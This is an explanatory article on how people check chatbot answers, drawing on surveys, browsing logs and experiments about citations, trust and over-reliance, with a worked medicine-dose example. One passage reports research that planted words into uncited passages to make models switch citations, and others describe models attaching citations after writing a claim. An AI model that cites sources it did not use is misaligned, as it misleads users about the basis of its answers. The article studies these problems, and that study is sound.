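# How people check AI answers, and how partial confirmation misleads them

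## What it takes to check an AI answer

Checking an AI answer means comparing what a chatbot has written with another source before relying on it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing. People ask them about health, money, work and school. The answers read smoothly whether or not they are right, so some people open the links in an answer, search the web, ask the same chatbot again or try another. Others accept the answer without checking it. Most research on these habits comes from human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use software.

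### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot can answer with or without searching the web. Without a search, the model has only its parameters to work from, the numbers adjusted during training. According to OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the model predicts the next most likely word, one word at a time, and keeps no copies of the texts it learned from. Chance plays a part, so the same question can get different answers. Such an answer has no underlying document that a reader can check. If it names a source, the model has generated the name in the same way as the rest of the answer. In interviews by Warren, Eser and colleagues for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), one user described links to websites that did not exist.

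*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI errors sound so plausible. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of model quality give points only for right answers, so guessing raises the score. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different exact dates, all wrong.

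When a chatbot searches, it sends queries to a search engine and the model writes its answer using the results. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, another help page, explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more narrower queries and may send more after seeing the first results. The model also decides whether to search. The *Web search tool* page of Claude Platform Docs, Anthropic's documentation for developers, lists topics Claude looks up, such as current prices and recent news, and topics it answers directly, such as "established facts". The dose of a common medicine could belong to either group, so a reader should look for links before assuming that a search took place.

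A link beside a sentence does not guarantee that the page supports it. The search may have returned a page on a related subject, or the model may have added a detail that the page lacks. The model can also write the sentence first and attach a citation afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had small open models answer questions from five passages, citing one passage per sentence. Then they copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the four words were added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. The base model, before any search-specific training, switched to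 the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a fourth set drawn from other web pages. These figures measure how easily planted words can change a citation, not how often users would encounter bad links.

In a related experiment, Van Dort and Heuss (2026, *How Do LLMs Cite?*) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of the model's internal state between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. They call a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful if the model actually used the page. Someone checking an answer only needs the citation to be correct, and an unfaithful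 citation can still be correct. But citing a page because a name matches does little to ensure that the page supports the sentence. Larger commercial systems may attach their links differently, though OpenAI warns that citations can be incorrect and tells users to open them.

### The four steps of a check

In an invented example, the parent of a four-year-old with a blocked nose asks a chatbot about a decongestant syrup. The chatbot replies that the syrup relieves a blocked nose and that the dose for children aged two and over is 5 ml three times a day, and it links to an online pharmacy. The leaflet in the box gives the same dose, but only for children aged six and over. The chatbot is right about the medicine and the dose but wrong about the age limit, and this child is too young for the syrup.

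The reply contains two claims, meaning statements that can each be true or false on their own. The first is that the syrup relieves a blocked nose. The second is the dose, which includes the age limit as a condition. Researchers divide answers in different ways. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, judged whole sentences, though they acknowledged that one sentence may hold several checkable statements. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used a language model to split answers into the smallest factual statements it could find. Smaller statements are easier to check, but splitting can remove their conditions. If the second claim loses its age limit and becomes "the dose is 5 ml three times a day", a page about six-year-olds will confirm it.

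A check of this reply takes four steps.

**Deciding to check.** The parent has to decide whether to check before knowing if anything is wrong, so the decision depends on the stakes, how sure the answer sounds, and how much time there is. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she were in a rush. If the parent accepts the reply as it stands, that is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting an answer that is right.

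**Choosing where to look.** The parent can follow the pharmacy link, run a search, ask a chatbot again, read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. The wording of an answer can hide how little there is to follow. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of a chatbot that writes "according to the agency's official notice" and does not show the notice. In the stored conversations they analysed, 31.9 per cent of the relevant answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, and 1.33 per cent contained a written-out web address. (The stored text does not always preserve the links that a user saw, so the real gap may be smaller.)

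Where a person checks an answer also determines whether agreement counts as corroboration. Agreement corroborates an answer only when it comes from a source that did not get its information from the answer or the answer's own sources. A pharmacist with a medicines handbook can corroborate the dose in the reply, unlike a parenting blog that copied its dose from the linked pharmacy.

**Judging whether the finding supports the claim.** A source supports a claim when it states or implies the whole claim, with every condition in it. Liu and colleagues gave their judges a handy test: would an ordinary listener agree to the sentence "According to this page", followed by the claim? Partial support means that the source backs some parts of the claim and is silent on the others or contradicts them. A topical match is a source on the same subject as the claim, whether or not it supports it. For the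 syrup, the possible findings sort like this:

| What the parent finds | How it bears on the dose claim |
|---|---|
| 5 ml three times a day, for children aged two and over | Support |
| 5 ml three times a day, no age given | Partial support, silent on the age |
| 5 ml three times a day, for children aged six and over | Partial support, contradicts the age |
| An article on blocked noses that mentions the syrup | Topical match and nothing more |

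A source can support a claim that is false. The limit in the example is really six, so the page in the top row would be supporting a false claim.

Gaps between an answer and its source are easy to miss. In a sample output in the Claude Platform Docs, the model says when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born and that he was born in Petoskey, Michigan. The quotation attached to the citation, which the system cuts off at about 150 characters, includes the date but not the town. The full page may well name Petoskey, but a reader who stops at the quotation has only partial support. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, one answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The cited NASA page was about the telescope and such a planet, but it reported that Webb had confirmed the planet's existence, and Liu and colleagues counted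 it as no support.

The two audits also differ in how they treat details that a page leaves out. Liu and colleagues group missing and contradicted details under partial support, whereas Vykopal and colleagues label them separately as "unverifiable" and "contradicted". The parent should also separate them, because a page that gives no age is a reason to keep looking, while one that gives the age as six is a reason not to give the medicine. Two incomplete pages can sometimes provide full support together, if one gives the dose, the other gives the age, and both describe the same product.

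People who check AI answers do not always say exactly what they are looking for. A respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) described searching for "reputable sources that echo what AI is saying", but did not specify how much of the claim those sources had to support. A checker's hit rate is the share of wrong claims that they recognise as wrong after examining them.

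**Drawing a conclusion about the whole answer.** Suppose the parent opens the pharmacy page, finds the syrup and the 5 ml dose but no age limit, and decides that the answer is fine. The parent has checked the medicine and the dose and inferred that the age limit is also right. This is a spot-check, which means checking some claims or answers and judging the rest by the result. Official advice doesn't cover this step. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source "to check that it supports the answer", but a source usually sits beside only one of an answer's many sentences.

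### How much a finding should count

A rule of probability called Bayes' rule states how far a finding should shift someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 4 to 1 that a claim is true mean that it is four times as probable to be true as false, which is a probability of 80 per cent. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. With *T* for "the claim is true" and *F* for the finding, the same rule in symbols is

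$$\frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(\text{not } T \mid F)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid \text{not } T)}$$

Say the parent starts at 4 to 1 on the dose claim and then finds a second, unconnected pharmacy that gives the same dose with the same age limit. Suppose such a page would turn up in 60 cases out of 100 if the claim were true, and in 6 out of 100 if it were false, because mistakes also circulate. The likelihood ratio is 60/6 = 10, and the sum is

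4 × 10 = 40

or odds of 40 to 1, about 98 per cent. In the example as told the claim is false, so this parent would have had bad luck; strong evidence misleads now and then.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the page felt reassuring, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The ratio depends on whether the parent would have been just as likely to find the same thing if the claim were wrong, so a page that merely matches the topic counts for little. Each ratio applies to only one claim, so a page can be strong evidence for the dose and almost none for the age. The parent can multiply the ratios of two pages only if neither copied the other or a common source, which is why independent corroboration matters in practice.

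### What each kind of study can show

Surveys are the obvious way to learn how people think they check AI answers and why, but they are poor at measuring how often people do it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) compared people's own estimates of their phone and other digital media use with automatic logs. The correlation was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average estimate came within 5 per cent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons, and overestimates were exactly as common as underestimates. The studies did not cover checks of chatbot answers, but a quick click on a source is the same sort of small, frequent act that people find hard to recall.

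Logs record what people do with an answer's references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, recorded how often 12 students hovered over or clicked on the references of nine chatbots. Both rates were below 25 per cent on every chatbot. A low click rate can be consistent with a survey in which nearly everyone claims to check sometimes, since a person who opens one link for every ten answers fits both. Logs don't show whether someone read the page they opened, and click counts miss people who read only a preview.

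Stored conversations are plentiful but show less of how people check answers. Biswas and Lin classified 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Their data don't include clicks on sources or browsing elsewhere, so a user who spent ten minutes verifying an answer, found it correct and moved on to the next question would count as simply accepting it.

Think-aloud sessions, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, give the best view of why someone stops checking or continues. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) combined such sessions with logs while participants fact-checked articles based on data. One participant saw two AI tools agree and still went to a charting tool "to make sure". Another began by relying on AI and changed approach after it gave a wrong verdict, a reason that a log alone would not show. These sessions are usually small, though,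 and talking to a researcher may make people more careful than they are at home.

Only experiments can show what changes people's accuracy, because the researcher decides at random who sees what. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, while a browser extension recorded every page they visited. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also logged clicks and searches, and compared them with participants' own reports of what they had relied on. These experiments are somewhat artificial. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* earned £0.10 a question and had little personally at stake. Because the chatbot was built to be wrong half the time, the experiment can show how people treat wrong answers but not how often they encounter them. Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment,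 with 5,151 people, but each person rated a single ready-made conversation, so it measured their impressions rather than how they search for evidence.

Many of these studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Ouyang and Narechania collected their data in July 2025 from systems that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they warn that updates may change how references behave. Vykopal and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, cited pages supported 74 to 86 per cent of the factual statements in chatbots' answers, depending on the chatbot. Such error rates go out of date with each new model. The way people read a page and decide that they have seen enough probably changes more slowly, so the findings about people may stay accurate for longer. However, people who meet fewer mistakes may also come to check less.

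## Who checks, how often, and which answers

Checking every claim would use up much of the time that a chatbot saves. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 per cent of messages in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, so people have to choose which ones to check. Their survey answers about these choices differ somewhat from the behaviour that researchers record.

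### What people say they check

In May 2025 Warren and colleagues used the polling company YouGov to survey 1,000 adults in the United States who used chatbots at least once a month. They turned away 1,586 people who used chatbots less often, and chose the sample to resemble the adult population in age, gender, race and education. In the sample, 947 people checked answers some of the time, 39 never did and 14 always did.

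"Some of the time" is a broad category here. The figure appears to come from people rating how often they use each of seven methods, from "never" to "always", so it would group someone who rarely does more than ask a friend about an answer with someone who looks up most of what a chatbot writes. Another question gives a better idea of frequency. On a scale of 1 to 5, people's average agreement that they often double-check AI answers was 3.41. Their average was also near the midpoint, at 3.12, for a statement that sounds like the opposite, that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false.

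The most common methods were looking for more information online, reading the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other internet users had written. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot to rate its own confidence. People could give more than one reason for checking, and 58.5 per cent said they wanted accurate information for themselves, 52.2 per cent wanted to be sure before passing it on, 39.8 per cent were testing how accurate the AI was, and 38.9 per cent checked because the subject was important or high-stakes.

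Warren and colleagues report that 95.4 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer, but "somewhat" was the second-lowest of five options, and 44.7 per cent chose "quite" or "extremely". The survey did not test whether respondents could judge answers correctly. In the previous 30 days, 81 per cent had come across an inaccurate answer. The other 19 per cent may have received good answers or missed the bad ones.

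People also say that they check some kinds of answer more than others. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people recruited from online technology communities. Most were students, more than half were aged 18 to 24, and three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. Two-thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Pyae then asked which kinds of output they always verify:

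| Kind of output | Share who say they always verify it |
|---|---|
| Facts | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

The order makes sense, because people can look up whether a date is right but not whether a party idea is good. The levels are harder to believe, because a far larger share of people claim to "always" verify facts in this survey than in the YouGov sample, where 14 in 1,000 always checked. The two surveys sampled different groups and asked different questions, and it is easy to tick "facts" on a list of things one always verifies.

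Mistakes about health can be harmful, but the one survey that compared chatbots with other sources of health information found that few chatbot users checked the answers. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 12 of them had cross-checked what it told them, compared with 144 of 291 search engine users and 63 of 203 health website users. Thirty of the 63 chatbot users had followed the advice, so at least 18 followed it without reporting a cross-check.

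With a group this small, the true rate of cross-checking could plausibly lie anywhere between about 11 and 30 per cent, even if the sample were random. The difference between chatbot and search-engine users may also reflect how search engines work, since they return a page of links and opening a second one is a sort of cross-check. A smaller share of chatbot users had asked about medication (27 per cent, against 51 per cent of search-engine users), so some of them may have had less reason to check.

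### What people did when researchers logged their browsing

Yazan and colleagues recorded behaviour directly in their experiment with six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, chosen at random. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 199 of the 231 who finished, excluding those who seemed inattentive. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, appeared on every question page with its answer already showing, and participants had to stay on each page for at least ten seconds.

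The wrong answers were near misses. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, and the wrong answer was a mosquito, which kills by spreading disease rather than by eating people. Participants could question the chatbot, press a "Web Search" button that opened Google results, or use any other source. The researchers divided the pages that the browser extension logged into AI pages (other chatbots and AI-written search summaries) and all other pages.

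Most participants opened non-AI pages either for all six questions or for none. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one such page for every question, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. If each person had decided by coin toss whether to check each question, about three people would have checked all six and about three would have checked none. Some of the 63 used AI pages instead, but 28 per cent of all participants opened no pages at all.

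At the end of the study, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. From the replies, the researchers classed 33 people as always checking and 115 as checking under certain conditions, while 51 did not mention checking. But only 54 people opened non-AI pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 conditional checkers must have opened them for every question or for none. People seem to overestimate how selective they are, although a few of the 61 may have varied their use of AI pages or described what they do at home.

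The researchers then tested what went along with opening a non-AI page. Trust in chatbots had by far the largest effect. Compare an average participant with someone one standard deviation more trusting, which means more trusting than roughly five in six of the others. The model's coefficient for trust is −2.72, and

$$e^{-2.72} \approx 0.07$$

so the more trusting person had about one-fifteenth of the odds of opening a page. More trusting people were likelier to put further questions to the chatbot that had given the answer. A belief that the question was hard for the chatbot raised the odds of opening a non-AI page by about half for each standard deviation. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference, and neither did a chattier chatbot that used emojis.

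Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked, either. The estimated odds of opening a non-AI page were 1.02 times as high for a right answer as for a wrong one, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 1.7. The estimate is imprecise because it depends mainly on 54 people. The other 145 checked every answer or none, so their checking could not vary with whether an answer was right. A modest tendency to check wrong answers more often could have gone unnoticed, though a strong one probably would not have.

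Participants rated how hard each question was for the chatbot only after they had answered it, and rated their trust in chatbots after all six questions. Someone who searched and found that the chatbot had made a mistake had good reason to give it a worse rating. Distrust may therefore be a result of checking as well as a reason for it.

The surveys do not settle whether trust reduces checking. Pyae found no detectable link between the two (a correlation of 0.01, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking). One respondent usually trusted the chatbot's answers but always checked them. However, Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and such crude measures tend to hide a relationship. Yun and Bickmore found a weak negative correlation (−0.13) between liking AI and cross-checking health information from any online source. Trust probably does reduce checking,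 but by less in daily life than in the experiment.

The experiment probably also overstates how much people check. Yazan and colleagues paid participants £12.50 an hour, plus £0.10 a question, to answer factual questions, and placed a search button beside each one. Participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who opened the survey gave up after reading that they had to install it, and those who stayed may be unusually conscientious. The low stakes would have reduced checking, and some participants may have searched in another window to avoid the tracking. Still, people at home have no such button and no researcher watching, so the 82 participants who checked every question are a poor guide to ordinary use.

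### Checking within the conversation

Stored conversations come from ordinary use, but they contain only the checking that people do by writing back to the chatbot. Biswas and Lin examined 368,644 cases in which a user replied to an answer that could be checked. In 28.7 per cent of them, the user disputed the answer or asked for evidence or confirmation. The rate was 30.3 per cent in a collection of conversations that people chose to share publicly, and 25.2 per cent in one from volunteers who let researchers keep their ChatGPT chats. The first group may have shared conversations because something in them went wrong.

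These requests and objections were concentrated in certain conversations. That resembles the split in the experiment, though users may object more in some conversations because the chatbot keeps making mistakes. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" can't corroborate a claim, whatever the reply, because the reply comes from the same source.

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used its own models to look for eleven habits of skilled use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 85.7 per cent of the conversations, users kept refining an answer instead of taking the first version. Refining is not the same as checking, since a user can ask for a shorter email without checking whether it is true. But users who refined were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the gap as 14.7 percentage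 points. Together, these figures imply that roughly 18 per cent of users who refined questioned the reasoning, compared with 3 per cent of those who didn't.

About one conversation in eight produced a finished item, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. In these conversations, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. If users question the reasoning in about 16 per cent of conversations overall, as the figures above imply, the 3.1-point difference is a relative reduction of about a fifth.

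Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also offers less worrying explanations: accuracy may matter less in a page layout than in a legal analysis, and people may test code by running it, which would not appear in the conversation. The sample excludes single-question chats and probably overrepresents early adopters. These data can't establish that polish discourages checking, though the suspicion is reasonable.

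### Cost against expected benefit

Most of these patterns make sense if people treat a check as something that costs effort and might pay off. Biswas and Lin use this idea to explain why the same person might check one answer and let another pass. In its simplest form, a check is worth making when

$$p \times h \times L > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *h* is the hit rate, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check. (The rule leaves out the risk that a check persuades someone to reject a right answer.)

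Take the parent with the syrup, and suppose that 5 per cent of such answers are wrong, that the parent would spot 60 per cent of the mistakes, and that acting on a wrong dose would do harm worth £500 to avoid. Then

0.05 × 0.6 × £500 = £15

If reading the leaflet costs £1 in time and trouble, the parent should read it. If the question is when a film came out and a mistake would cost 50p in embarrassment, the same calculation values a check at only 1.5p, so it is sensible to accept the answer unchecked. At this error rate and cost, checking is worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about £33. If only 1 per cent of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to about £167, so people who check less as chatbots improve aren't necessarily being careless.

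One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to use the chatbot's stated confidence to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, and so treated it as a replacement for checking.

The rule also helps explain the all-or-nothing result. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, every question carried the same small reward, and each search took about the same effort. If a participant could not tell which answers were wrong, *p* was also the same for all six questions, and the rule gave the same result for each. That participant should check every answer or none, depending on how reliable they think chatbots are in general. But habit would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

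The 82 people who always checked must have had reasons besides money. With half the answers wrong and 10p at stake, a perfect check was worth 5p, which is about 14 seconds' pay at £12.50 an hour. They probably wanted to get the answer right, or thought the researchers expected them to search.

### When people cannot tell which answers are risky

People usually know how serious a mistake would be for them and how long a check would take, but they find it much harder to judge how likely an answer is to be wrong. Language models produce errors that look like facts, as Kalai and colleagues' birthday example showed, so the wording is little help in spotting them. In a study by Warren and colleagues, people who had to study a reply for at least 30 seconds still rated wrong replies almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 against 3.78 out of 5.

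The signals people use to judge answers can mislead them. Many participants told Yazan and colleagues that they checked when an answer sounded wrong. Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, perhaps because an almost correct answer sounds right to someone who half remembers the subject. Thinking a question was too hard for the chatbot helped people reject its wrong answers but also made them reject right ones.

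A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a person gets 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, has time to check 20, and recognises 60 per cent of the wrong ones they examine. The number of errors they catch depends on how well they choose the 20:

| Chance of checking a wrong answer, compared with a right one | Wrong answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 1.1 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
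| The same | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Twice as high | 3.6 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| Wrong answers always come first | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Every row takes the same effort. In the second row, the person is no more likely to suspect a wrong answer than a right one, which is close to the estimate from the browser experiment. The first row could occur if people check polished work less carefully and polished work contains more mistakes. This is at least possible, since Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most on the most complex tasks.

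Someone who can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong can still check the ones where a mistake would do harm. Suppose 20 of the 100 answers matter and errors are spread evenly, so that two of the important answers are wrong. A person who checks those 20 will catch 1.2 of the two serious errors on average. Someone who checks 20 answers at random will, on average, check only four of the important ones and catch 0.24 serious errors. Choosing by stakes catches five times as many serious errors, though no more errors in total. Unfortunately, fewer than four in ten people in the YouGov survey gave high stakes as a reason for checking.

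Experience does little to correct a wrong estimate of *p*, because people learn how often a chatbot is wrong mostly by catching its errors. With the same 10 per cent error rate and 60 per cent hit rate, a person who checks 50 of 100 answers will find about three errors. Someone who checks only five will most likely find none, and may conclude that checking is unnecessary.

There is some evidence of this in real conversations. For *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models rate the user's skill and identify failures in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations. They excluded two unusual groups of conversations from most of the analysis. The models found failures in 64 per cent of the most skilled users' conversations and 24 per cent of the least skilled users'. However, some failures were invisible, meaning that the conversation seemed to end well although the answer fell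 short. These made up 86 per cent of failures among the least skilled users and 22 per cent among the most skilled.

Those percentages exaggerate the difference between the groups. Multiplying them gives the share of all conversations with invisible failures, which was about 21 per cent in the least skilled group and 14 per cent in the most skilled, who also brought harder tasks. The grading also accounts for part of the link between low skill and invisible failures, because passive acceptance counted as a sign of low skill and a failure is more likely to be visible when the user objects to it. Potts and Sudhof do show that a user's silence is weak evidence that an answer was good. Likewise, users who remember no mistakes in months of unchecked answers have only weak evidence that those answers were good.

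## Following the links a chatbot provides

Opening the links in an answer is usually the easiest way to start checking it, because the reader doesn't have to think of a search. The reader can then see whether the page supports the claim, but the page doesn't corroborate the claim if the chatbot took the claim from it. Links may also make an answer look more reliable to people who never open them.

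### How often people open the links

*How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026) cites a survey across 45 markets in which 4 per cent said they always or often click through from a chatbot's answer to the original source, against 19 per cent for search engines. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the paper does not specify the group on which either percentage is based, and only 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news each week. If the 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed rather than of chatbot users, as many as two-fifths of those weekly users could be clicking through regularly.

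Google now places AI Overviews, summaries written by its Gemini model, above the results of many searches. In 2025 the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share their data. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) reports that Pew found people were less likely to click on search results when an overview appeared, and more likely to stop browsing there. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33 per cent. Searchers who skip the ordinary results lose the chance to come across a second source there, though some lost clicks do no harm, such as when a person only wanted the running time of a film.

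In experiments, people click more when a researcher is watching. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran think-aloud sessions over video calls, and participants checked the sources in 63.8 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT provided any. In a later online experiment, people clicked on a source for only 25.8 per cent of the answers that had them. Most of those clicks came from the 45 participants, out of 308, who clicked on all four occasions when they could, while 189 never clicked. Yazan and colleagues found a similar all-or-nothing split.

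Click counts leave out people who look at a source link without opening it. Cho and Lim tracked the eye movements of 23 students as they read simulated chatbot answers in four layouts. The students noticed source cards above the answer almost at once, and bare web addresses below the text last. Some chatbots also display a passage from the source, which a reader can check without leaving the answer. But readers who only look often take in little more than the source's name. Cho and Lim describe an earlier study in which one participant checked only that sources existed.

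### What unopened citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect trust by varying them at random. In March 2024, 303 people from Prolific each typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in no more than three sentences. Each group's answers had no citations, one or five, shown as numbers in square brackets. Moving the mouse over a number displayed a web address. Participants then rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

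For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links came from a Google search for the text of the answer. These pages were relevant, but the model had not used them. The other 87 people saw links picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might come with a link about tax.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust modestly, by less than a fifth of the typical spread between ratings, and four more had no detectable further effect.

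Ding and colleagues conclude that trust rose even when the citations were random, but this is the weakest part of their evidence. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that relevant citations added 0.394 points and that making them random took away 0.268. The net effect of random citations is therefore

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

points. Judging by the number of ratings and their spread, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so random citations may have had no effect at all. The true margin is wider still, because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave ten. Other evidence points the same way as their conclusion, however. Cho and Lim cite a large experiment by Li and Aral in which links raised trust in AI search even when the information was incorrect or fictitious.

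Higher trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since the answer may be right. Ding and colleagues measured how reliable the answers seemed but did not grade them, so their experiment can't show whether citations lead people to accept wrong answers.

### Whether checking lowers trust

Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as checking the answer. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had a citation (9.8 per cent), and people who checked an answer tended to trust it less.

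People may have checked answers because they already doubted them, or checking may have given them a reason to doubt. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, which fits the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. If an irrelevant citation had damaged people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of the next few answers should also have fallen. They detected no such fall, though with so few checks they could have missed a small one.

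Some participants probably noticed the irrelevant addresses. People checked citations less often when they were random. They couldn't have known the citations were random before first checking, so a few may have looked once and given up. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations.

Moving the mouse over a citation is also a poor measure of checking. It shows the link's address but not the page's content, and it can happen by accident, which is more likely with five citations on the screen than with one. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 were counted as checking at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. To find out whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to choose at random who opens the links.

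### When links help people reject wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered all eight questions and got half of them wrong, which participants did not know. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers, and each set included one answer with three links, one with a paragraph of explanation, one with both and one with neither. Participants could open the links but had been asked not to search elsewhere.

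The table gives the share of participants whose final answer matched Theta's:

| Theta's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Links reduced over-reliance by 10 percentage points when the answer had no explanation and by about 6 when it had one. Since real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, the smaller figure is probably more realistic. Links did not make people reject correct answers, and if anything, people agreed with those slightly more often.

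When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked its links gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who ignored the links and 19.5 per cent for those given no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap may come from more careful people clicking more. Those who clicked also spent roughly two minutes on the question instead of one.

Even so, people who opened at least one link caught only 37 per cent of the wrong answers, although Kim and colleagues had found the linked pages to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. The questions were deliberately hard, with wrong answers that sounded plausible, so people may catch a larger share of everyday mistakes.

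Participants in the experiment also rated each answer's justification on a seven-point scale. Those who clicked gave lower ratings, by 0.25 points for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones. What they read on the pages probably lowered their opinion of the wrong answers. People clicked about equally often on right and wrong answers, so they apparently couldn't tell in advance which were wrong, and the two differences should have been similar if doubt before clicking were the only cause.

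The findings of Kim and colleagues and Ding and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Links made answers look better in both experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding links to a wrong answer without an explanation raised its average rating for justification from 2.81 to 3.90. Agreement with those answers fell, though, because some people opened the links and found a reason to disagree. Ding and colleagues did not measure agreement, and nearly half of the people who saw citations in their study saw random ones, which could not have helped anyone find a mistake. Kim and colleagues warn that junk links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

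Their data show no sign that links made people who ignored them more likely to accept wrong answers. This is only mildly reassuring because participants accepted about four in five wrong answers even without links, which left little room for an increase.

### What people look for in a source

People may open a good page and still accept a wrong answer because they read too little of the page or are looking for something else. In the summer of 2023, Dabran-Zivan and colleagues watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 use Google and Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot now called Copilot. Participants advised an imaginary friend on problems such as whether to buy an expensive juice detox kit. They used both tools for each problem, in alternating order.

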